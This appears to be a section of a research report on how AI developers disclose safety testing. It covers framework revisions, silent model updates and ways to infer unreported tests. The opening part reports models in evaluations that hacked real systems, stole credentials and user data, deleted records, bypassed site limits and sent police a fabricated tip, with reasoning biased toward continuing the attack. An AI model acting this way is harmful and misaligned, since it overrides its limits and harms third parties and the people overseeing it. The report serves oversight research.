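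Anthropic had run these tests and kept complete transcripts, but had not noticed the events. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed them either. Such rare events are hard to find by sampling. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts, chosen at random, would have had about a 4% chance of opening one of the six that recorded them.

In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and staff came across them while preparing material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of tests and training. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again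 and nothing else as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything they saw was part of a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

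Resampling experiments had changed Anthropic's view. Staff restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but went on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue with the task, and that its conduct was reckless. The assessment adds that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, whereas the July account mentions only stolen credentials and access to a database.

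Readers could not have learned about the open connection from the earlier system cards, because Anthropic discovered it only in July. Its stated practice was to keep most of its hacking tests off the internet and to tell the model so. If a card repeated that description, Anthropic would have believed it, but it would have been false for these runs. The cards did contain some warning about the models' conduct. According to Anthropic, they had described milder forms of both faults, including a case in which Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing in a business simulation after calling it unethical, and one in which Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's processes for users' credentials.

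Anthropic's pre-release tests had not led it to expect anything so severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution, but it has since added one. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply outside a simulation.

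In a separate case, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. An accurate account of test conditions therefore has to specify both what the developer intended and what the model could reach.

In October, Anthropic disclosed milder incidents from other evaluations and internal use. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real forms, exploited a flaw in a university's server and obtained public data without paying the fee. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide. The police department marked it as spam, and Anthropic did not find it until 28 September, a delay the department called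 unacceptable.

Anthropic kept most of the affected organisations' names confidential at their request. It considers the harm minimal. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company said it would keep searching its transcripts and report what it found. More reports may therefore follow the one from October.

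### Why these cases are not a random sample

The reason each of these records became public affects what is in it. Lawyers for a state suing a company choose the documents that hurt the company's defence. Journalists are more likely to write about fake children's accounts than about a well-run test with a dull result. OpenAI had to explain the GPT-4o update because its users could see the fault. Anthropic searched its transcripts after another company's models broke into a third company's servers.

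The unpublished results that become public can give a distorted picture of the rest if alarming results are more likely to come out than dull ones. Suppose developers have 1,000 unpublished test results, of which 100 are alarming. If each alarming result has a 5% chance of becoming public and each dull one has a 0.1% chance, about five alarming results and one dull one will come out. An observer who treated those six as typical would conclude that more than 80% of unpublished results were alarming, when the true share was 10%.

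METR's reviews have the opposite bias. Anthropic volunteered for them, chose much of the material, and kept the right to veto the two in 2026. A company that expected a damning review would be less likely to invite one. So the finding that Anthropic's redactions were mostly justified cannot be assumed to apply to developers that have never offered to let an outsider judge theirs.

A company's willingness to disclose also affects how bad it looks. Anthropic appears in this evidence more often than any other developer, partly because it let METR publish criticisms and searched hundreds of millions of its own transcripts. A company that had never searched would have no incidents to report, so counting known faults by company would favor those that search least.

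The cases still show that a company can miscount a survey, report a score that it later thinks is too high, or describe a test environment incorrectly in good faith. One documented example of each is enough to establish this. Estimating how often these things happen, and how large the reporting gap usually is, would need a different kind of evidence.

### Audits and embedded assessors

A less selective record would require outsiders to examine companies regularly, whether or not anything has gone wrong. METR recommends that the whole industry adopt periodic third-party assessments of the risks from AI used inside companies. It designed the Frontier Risk Report for this purpose, to assess companies instead of particular models, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. It wants future rounds to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.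 In its reviews of individual reports, METR aims to end the company's general veto and let it control only redactions.

Anthropic has adopted parts of such a system. In its April 2026 risk update, it said it would ask all internal and external reviewers who saw the redacted text to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, may also request an external review of a risk report. The trust had not done so for the August 2026 report, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), so the option added little assurance in that case.

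Embedded assessors go further, because they work inside the company and don't rely only on the documents it prepares. METR drew on one such red-teaming exercise at Anthropic for the Frontier Risk Report. METR's investigation of the hacking incidents will share some of these features. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. That permission could matter a good deal, given the dispute at OpenAI over what its safety researchers were allowed to tell METR.

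An assessor with this kind of access could also check whether a developer ran tests that it never mentioned, a question that METR's reviews have mostly left open. METR started from the reports that Anthropic had written and asked whether the evidence supported them. It expressly did not judge whether Anthropic had been right to leave out the other information that it shared privately. To find unmentioned tests, an assessor would have to start from the developer's own test logs and compare them with the system card. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that a company can examine its logs on that scale, although Anthropic was looking for signs of internet access, not for missing results.

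## Finding changes between published versions

Outsiders rarely see a developer's test logs, but they can save copies of what it publishes. When a company replaces its safety framework, a reader with both versions can see which promises about testing have changed, whether or not the company mentioned the changes.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and noticed that some commitments had weakened between versions. They pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat unless a company provides a change log and explains its reasons. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured this problem by estimating how many of the changes to a company's promises a reader could learn about from the company's own account of the revision.

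### How Zhu compared the versions

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of the twelve frameworks, some from the Internet Archive, along with any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Each file has a hash, a string of characters computed from its contents. Changing even a comma changes the hash, so other researchers can check that they are reading the same document.

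Hashes also help because companies sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Most only fixed links or typing errors, but Meta's changed which models its framework covered. In February 2025, version 1.1 applied to models that matched or exceeded the most capable existing ones, but by late March it applied only to models that exceeded them.

Zhu then divided each framework into individual commitments to a practice. Wording as firm as "must" or as weak as "may" counts. A description of current practice, such as "we test every new model", counts as the firmest kind of commitment. Most categories of commitment concern testing, including what the company will test for, what triggers a test, who else takes part and what the company must do after a bad result. The rest cover governance, security and safeguards.

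Zhu then looked for each commitment in the next version and recorded whether the company had retained, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or relocated it to another document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu coded commitments with no predecessor as added, and those that became stronger in one respect but weaker in another as weakened.

A change is material if it affects the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording and reordering alone don't count. Whether a deletion is material can depend on the original wording. Dropping cyberattacks from a list of dangers is material if the company had promised to test for dangers "including" cyberattacks, but not if it had mentioned them only "for example".

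Finally, Zhu checked each material change against the company's change log, announcement or other published explanation. A change is announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. It is silent if there is an account but it doesn't identify the change at all. This gives two rates:

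Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ material changes

### Microsoft's 2026 revision

Microsoft's change log for its February 2026 framework lists six items in 291 words. Zhu found 21 material changes, of which Microsoft had announced 3, partly announced 5, and left 13 unannounced.

Strict rate = (13 + 5) ÷ 21 = 0.86

Lenient rate = 13 ÷ 21 = 0.62

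One partly announced change is to how often Microsoft reviews the framework. The company had promised to discuss possible improvements every six months, and the new version says at least every twelve. The change log describes this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers would learn that the timing had changed, but not that reviews could now be half as frequent.

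These rates are poor evidence that Microsoft was hiding bad news. On the strict count, it failed to announce 8 of its 9 weakenings, but it also failed to announce 3 of its 4 strengthenings and 7 of its 8 new commitments, which a company trying to look good would have advertised. It seems likelier that the changes went unannounced because the change log was very short.

### Eight revisions together

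| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
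| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Across the eight revisions, 252 of the 392 material changes (64%) were silent or only partly announced, and 118 (30%) were silent.

These totals leave out the companies' best and worst practice. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, so it has no rate. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%. Anthropic published redlines (marked-up copies that show every edit) for five of its revisions. Zhu assumed a rate of zero for these and tested that assumption on one of them. Its redline marked all five material changes, whereas Anthropic's written summaries announced only three. Anthropic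 did not publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

Longer explanations aren't necessarily clearer. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 has more than 14,000 words, yet its strict rate is 0.67. Google DeepMind explained version 3.1 in 358 words and has the lowest rate in the table, though it had far fewer changes to explain. The rate tends to be lower when a company lists more separate items, but eight revisions are too few to be sure. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, which goes further than the explanations that California and the EU Code now call for.

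Most changes to existing commitments made them weaker. Across all twelve revisions that Zhu traced in full, including xAI's, companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, or 75%. Leaving out commitments that moved in both directions lowers the figure to 70%. Neither figure includes the 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's revision. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. These counts don't measure whether the new commitments made up for the losses.

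Some of the weakened promises were directly about testing:

- OpenAI had promised in 2023 to keep enabling outside research and government access for model releases. In version 2 only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remained, and none of the change log's twelve items mentioned this.
- Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 rate. The new version refers only to "historical rates". The company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
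- Anthropic had promised a comprehensive assessment when a model became notably better on risk-relevant tests, defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of improvements in training and elicitation. Version 3.0 replaced this with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule but did not mention dropping the fourfold trigger.

Meta was much clearer about one of the measures it weakened. It wrote in its change log that the measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

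On the strict count, developers did not announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Changes within one revision are not independent, but if all changes were, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions, though some had very few strengthenings to compare.

On the lenient count, companies were silent about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. So they left out both entirely at about the same rate, but described weakenings more vaguely. Zhu doesn't infer an intention to mislead, since the people who write a change log may just be keener on the new measures they have worked on.

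### How far the rates depend on the coding

Zhu wrote the codebook, settled the disputed cases and had a hypothesis about the result. No other person coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, made 165 of the 392 changes. Its combined strict rate of 62% is close to the overall rate, so the coding shows no obvious favouritism, but coding by other people would be a better check.

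Two Claude models that had not done the original coding each coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, and 0.92 for both models on the six outcomes. On whether the company had announced a change, it was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff recommends as a minimum even for tentative conclusions. These last two scores are also imprecise because the sample contained only 33 relevant changes.

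Nearly all the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. Both the strict rate and the finding that companies are vaguer about weakenings depend on this distinction. But the disagreements partly cancelled out. On the sample, the strict rate was 58% using Zhu's codes and 52% and 55% using the two models' codes.

The lenient rate has been less stable than the strict rate because it depends on the line between partly announced and silent changes. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed commitments, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate, which treats those two groups alike, moved only from 67% to 64%.

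Both rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a company weakens five promises in a section on outside testing and announces one of the changes. The silent share is 80% if the coder counts by promise but zero if the coder counts by section, because the company announced a change there. When Zhu recounted by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Counting by promise suits a reader who relies on a particular promise, while counting by section suits one who wants to know which parts of the framework to reread. Neither method weights changes by importance, so making reviews less frequent counts as much as dropping a commitment to pause training.

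Even perfect coding would measure what companies promise about testing, not what testing they do. A company can leave a promise unchanged and skip the test, or weaken a promise and still do what it had promised. After OpenAI weakened its promise of government access, it still gave both the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's CAISI early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

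### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Models also change between versions, sometimes without a new name, and a system card's results may then no longer describe the model customers are using. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update was one such change, and users noticed it only because the new behaviour was so obvious.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models: AI21, Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. They used only public documents and the APIs that customers' software uses to reach the models. A central question was whether an outsider could connect a published safety result to the exact model a company was serving.

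| What the company provides | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names with a date or version | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way for customers to stay on one exact version | 5 |
| A list showing which exact version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| The exact version tested, named in the safety report | 1, in part |
| A public way to confirm that the model now in use is the one tested | 0 |

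OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, for example, gave safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers could use a version dated 7 August 2025, but the card didn't specify which dated version had produced the scores. An auditor who repeated the tests and got a worse result couldn't tell whether the model had changed or the original score was wrong.

General names are even less stable. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over nineteen months. Anthropic comes closest to solving the problem. Its newer model names refer to fixed versions, and its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that Anthropic tested the final released version. But some of the card's dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

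A version name would not fully identify a system, because a company can change the standing instructions, the classifiers or how requests are routed between models without changing the model itself. Outsiders also have to trust the company that the version name returned by the API is accurate. The zero in the table therefore reflects a demanding standard, which a company could fail even after testing carefully and labelling honestly. Part of the standard is achievable, however. Replicate, which runs other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available.

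Independent testing could reveal some unannounced changes, but Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting such testing in their terms of service. Their count depends on a broad reading of those terms. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, while the other five have clauses against building competing products, which might or might not apply to an academic test.

One author did the scoring, and the other then checked whether the evidence justified it. At least one error remains, since the paper gives both three and four as the number of companies that document changes in a model's behaviour. The larger limitation is that the study measures only disclosure, so it can't show how often companies change a model without saying so, or how often such a change makes a published safety result wrong.

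### Checking a system card against a framework

Readers can also compare a framework with a later system card to see whether a company reports doing what it promised. They need the version of the framework that applied when the model came out. For each promise, they note the condition that triggers it, then look in the card for evidence that the condition applied and that the company acted.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is suitable for comparing versions because it links levels of capability to specific safeguards. It also commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its testing, results for each category of danger it tracks, and its reasons for deploying a model. In the accompanying announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each "frontier" release. The word "frontier" allows exceptions, such as GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI published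 no system card.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating triggers several requirements.

| Promise in the framework | What OpenAI reports in the card |
|---|---|
| Publish capability tests for each tracked category | Results on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
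| Have security controls that meet the High standard | A general description of the controls, with too little detail to judge whether they meet the standard |
| Have safeguards against misuse before outside release | A long description, with red-team results that include six complete universal jailbreaks of one safeguard |
| Have safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Monitoring of internal use that would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report, and a statement that the framework was not meant to require these safeguards here |

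The item in the last row led to a public dispute. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

In its defence, OpenAI says the misalignment safeguards are necessary only if a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction). In the card, OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and promised to make this meaning clearer in future versions.

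The framework's text gives each side some support. The words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the column that describes the risk. The next column, which lists the safeguards, requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use but does not repeat that condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post about version 2, interpreted the requirement much as the Midas Project later did, but added "probably". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the text did not look ambiguous.

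Another part of the framework seems to favour the critics. It lists the kinds of claim OpenAI might make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, and one is that the model can't act autonomously. This suggests that a lack of autonomy is an argument to make in the safeguards report, not a reason to omit the report. But if OpenAI judged the model correctly, the missing report might have reached a reassuring conclusion.

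That judgement is hard to check. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' opinions. Some outside evidence supports the judgement. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of its multi-stage hacking scenarios and often failed to keep its reasoning coherent between stages. But OpenAI's own simulated attacks suggested improved long-range autonomy, and CAISI saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of work.

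The public record doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. California's Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

Zhu's method could not have found this problem, because OpenAI explained its intended meaning in a system card and did not change the text of the Preparedness Framework. Zhu's collection, which runs to July 2026, contains no later version of the framework.

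The question came up again that month, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan's article *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026) reports the Midas Project's view that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, which would invalidate OpenAI's earlier defence. Several experts also thought the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

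The definition of the Critical level is also open to interpretation. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. The founder of the Midas Project thought the models had met the standard on a plain reading, but accepted that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models were Critical, the company did not say, but said it would publish a technical report after its review.

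## Inferring unreported practices from text

When a developer won't say whether it ran a test, outsiders can try to infer the answer from what it has published. They can start from a count of published results, look for traces of other tests in the text, or estimate how likely it is that a missing result exists. Each method depends on a fact or assumption that isn't in the publications.

### From the share reported to the share tested

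If developers don't invent results, the following holds for any group of models and any kind of test:

share of models with a reported test = share tested × share of tests reported

SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 3.6% of the Chinese models it checked. That figure is the left side of the equation. Both numbers on the right are unknown, and every row of this table is equally consistent with it.

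| Share of models tested | Share of tests reported |
|---|---|
| 3.6% | 100% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 36% | 10% |
| 100% | 3.6% |

Further evidence can narrow the range. Proof of unpublished tests would raise the minimum, for example from 3.6% to 5.1% if developers had tested the 13 models for which SemiAnalysis found some safety disclosure but no result. The maximum would fall with evidence about reporting habits. If developers published at least a fifth of their tests, they could have tested no more than 18% of the models. Checking internal records for a random sample of models would narrow the range from both ends.

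Readers cannot safely assume that developers who publish nothing resemble those who publish. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, shows the risk with a different kind of disclosure, the amount of computing used in training. In a selected set of 62 AI systems, estimates existed for all 35 whose weights anyone can download but were missing for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026. Costa argues that treating such gaps as random turns a pattern of institutional secrecy into a statistical assumption. Gaps in published safety results may not be random either, since a developer that tests little has less to publish.

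Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, list four possible explanations for a missing result: the developer didn't run the test, ran it without disclosing the result, excluded it for strategic reasons, or had a model to which it didn't apply. They didn't try to distinguish between these because the public record doesn't allow it. The calculation should exclude models to which a test doesn't apply, because including them makes developers look less thorough than they are.

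A missing score can wrongly suggest that a model is weak. In one of the study's comparisons, the Indian model Sarvam-105B has a published score of 90.6 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the leading foreign models have none. Their developers probably stopped reporting MMLU because strong models all do so well on it.

### Traces of other tests

Developers sometimes mention a test without giving its result. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) focuses on the model's voice features, but OpenAI adds in a footnote that it evaluated text and vision and found no incremental risks beyond those it had described for earlier models. The footnote is good evidence that OpenAI ran some such tests, but weak evidence that it withheld anything, because the results may hardly have changed and a passing mention may refer to a test reported elsewhere. In this case, an appendix gives some of the text scores.

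A vaguer mention of a practice supports a weaker inference. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that emotional dependency and distress were hard to measure, partly because their prevalence appeared to be low. OpenAI must have had some basis for thinking the prevalence was low, but it could have been an unpublished measurement of ChatGPT conversations or the impression of a few employees who had read some of them.

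When a developer publishes new results for an older model, it may have only recently run the tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests of emotional reliance and mental health, and used them to compare the 15 August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with an update launched on 3 October. OpenAI says it created these test sets for the October launch, so it probably went back and tested the August version for comparison. The addendum is therefore better evidence that these particular tests did not exist in August than that OpenAI hid their results.

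When a result disappears from a developer's publications, readers can conclude only that the developer stopped publishing it. For example, OpenAI announced in the GPT-5 system card that it would soon drop its standard test for disallowed content, on which recent models had scored close to perfect. Someone who read only a later card would notice that a safety test was missing and might suspect a bad score.

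A score can also change for reasons unrelated to the test. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5 card that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those it published at launch. So if a model's score falls from one card to the next, the company may have updated the model, changed the test or corrected a mistake.

The names in contributor lists and acknowledgements can be useful leads. The GPT-4o card lists METR, Apollo Research and Virtue AI as red-teaming organisations. For METR, an appendix also describes sample tasks and how long each would take a person. A reader could infer from a name alone that an organisation took part, but not what it tested, when, or what it found. Developers may also thank people whose work concerned an early version of a model or produced no useful results.

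A person's absence from these lists is weak evidence that they were not involved. OpenAI says it worked with more than 100 external red teamers on GPT-4o, but the system card names 97. Some testers may have preferred to stay anonymous, and one is listed with only an initial for a surname.

### An inference in court

A lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on an inference from changed test conditions. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT for months, died by suicide. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they use the GPT-5 system card to argue that OpenAI had improperly tested GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

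The GPT-5 card gave GPT-4o's scores on two sets of tests. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions in the standard set, which the plaintiffs say consisted of single prompts. It scored 73.5% in a newer set of conversations with several rounds. The plaintiffs conclude that OpenAI had evaluated the model's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts" and had concealed the danger of long conversations.

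This inference is partly sound. It is reasonable to conclude that the near-perfect scores OpenAI had been publishing did not measure how the model behaves in long conversations. OpenAI describes the newer set as "highly multiturn", unlike the standard one, and introduced it with ChatGPT agent, which came out more than a year after GPT-4o.

The broader claim about OpenAI's testing is less secure, because its red teamers had held conversations of several rounds with GPT-4o:

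| Phase of external red teaming | Testers | Type of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Single-turn |
| 2 | 30 | Single-turn and multi-turn |
| 3 | 65 | Multi-turn |
| 4 | 65 | Multi-turn, in real time |

The red teamers covered self-harm, among other topics, but this does not fully answer the plaintiffs either. The exercise focused on voice, and red teaming need not produce a score. The exercise also ran from early March to late June 2024, and the card doesn't specify which phases came before OpenAI launched the model on 13 May.

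The fall from 100% to 73.5% is also hard to interpret. OpenAI deliberately made the newer set harder and expected lower scores on it, so the number of rounds may explain only part of the difference. OpenAI would have to test the same model on the same requests in short and long conversations to measure that part. Both scores probably also come from the version of GPT-4o in use in August 2025, which may have behaved differently from the one the Raines' son used that spring.

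The plaintiffs have other evidence about long conversations. On the day they first filed the suit, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that it had learned this over time. The post shows that the company knew of the problem by then, but not when it found out. The complaint leaves open whether OpenAI discovered the weakness in its original tests or learned of it in the following months.

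PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny* reports that OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. By June 2026, the company faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026). Dated test logs from 2024 could resolve questions the system cards leave open. Litigation is one of the few ways to obtain them, as the New Mexico case against Meta showed.

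### How to read silence

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a developer ran a test it hasn't reported. The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates for any company. Suppose a test is 80% likely to have been run, and developers report 60% of such tests. If a system card doesn't mention the test, the probability that the developer ran it is

(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.32 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 62%

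If developers report 95% of such tests, the answer falls to about 17%. The reason is easier to see with 100 developers:

| | 60% of tests reported | 95% of tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the test and reported it | 48 | 76 |
| Ran the test and didn't report it | 32 | 4 |
| Didn't run the test | 20 | 20 |
| Share of silent developers that ran it | 32 of 52 (62%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |

So an unmentioned test probably didn't happen if the developer reports nearly all its tests, but probably did happen if it reports them selectively. Readers seldom know what share of its tests a developer reports, and that figure was also missing from the count of Chinese models.

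The inference also depends on how many developers run the test. Suppose a law requires it, so 99% of developers run it, and 95% of those report it. A developer that doesn't report the test is still about 83% likely to have run it, because so few developers skip it.

The calculation can also include traces in the text. Of the 52 silent developers in the first column, 32 ran the test. Suppose that 30% of those 32 include a passing remark that seems to refer to it. If only 2% of the other 20 include such a remark, perhaps because they meant a different test, a developer whose card has the remark is 96% likely to have run the test. If 20% of them include it, the probability is 71%, not much higher than the 62% for silent developers as a whole. Even a striking phrase is therefore weak evidence if developers who did not run the test often use it too.

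Several traces of an unreported practice may amount to only one piece of evidence. For example, a footnote, a blog post and a newspaper article may all repeat the same employee's statement.

These calculations also assume, unlike Dye's model, that developers are equally likely to report good and bad results.

### Correcting a machine coder's count

Searching thousands of pages for passing mentions is slow, so a researcher might use a language model to label the text. The model's mistakes can badly distort the count, especially when such mentions are rare.

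Here is another illustration. A machine coder flags 10% of passages as mentioning an unreported test. When people check its work, they find that it catches 90% of the real mentions (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 95% of the other passages (its specificity). The flags consist of real mentions that it caught and other passages that it flagged by mistake:

0.10 = 0.90 × true share + 0.05 × (1 − true share)

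Solving for the true share gives

(0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 5.9%

Of 1,000 passages, about 59 contain a real mention, and the coder catches 53 of them. It also wrongly flags 47 of the other 941. Nearly half of its flags are wrong, even though it classifies about 95% of all passages correctly.

The accuracy of the correction depends on how precisely the coder's error rates are known. Suppose the 95% specificity comes from 200 passages that people had judged to contain no mention, and the coder wrongly flagged 10 of them. The 95% interval for specificity is then about 91% to 97%, so the corrected share could be from about 1% to 8%, even if the sensitivity is exactly right. Checking about 1,800 such passages would estimate the specificity to within a percentage point and narrow the corrected share to roughly 5% to 7%.

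Error rates can also differ between companies. A coder may misread a developer that writes in vague terms much more often than one that names every test. Applying the same correction to both could make the vaguer developer appear to mention more unreported tests. A study that compares companies should therefore measure the coder's errors separately for each.

### How three other studies found unreported practice

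In three other fields, researchers have compared publications with other evidence and shown that a practice was more common than the publications suggested.

For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of studies of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the literature for matching publications. Because the agency had a register of the trials, they could also count the ones that were never published in a journal. The table uses the counts in Drug Store News' *NEJM report finds negative FDA reviews of antidepressants did not get published*.

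| Agency's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen 48 apparently positive trials out of 51 (94%). The agency judged only 38 of all 74 trials positive (51%). Researchers had published 97% of the positive trials but 39% of the others, so the assumption of equal reporting would have been badly wrong here. Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had a negative or questionable result.

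The comparison does not show whether companies never submitted the papers or journals rejected them. It also can't be applied directly to AI, because no regulator has a register of every safety test. Even the model reports that officials receive under the EU Code come from the developers, who may leave tests out.

Where no such register exists, researchers can use a baseline from an earlier period instead. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how many scientists used language models to write their abstracts. They took 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and calculated how often each word should have appeared in 2024 if the trend from 2021 to 2022 had continued. They left 2023 out of the baseline because ChatGPT was already available by then.

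The word "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. More common words had smaller ratios but larger absolute gaps. "Potential" appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts. The researchers then grouped words and compared the share of abstracts containing at least one word from a group with the expected share. A group of 291 rarer words gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate group of 10 common words gave 13.4. They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts. The true figure is probably higher, since a model can write an abstract that contains none of these words.

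The researchers repeated the calculation for earlier years to see whether such jumps were normal. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected frequency by more than one percentage point. Several did during the pandemic, but almost all of them were related to subject matter, such as "respiratory", whereas nearly all the words that jumped in 2024 were stylistic.

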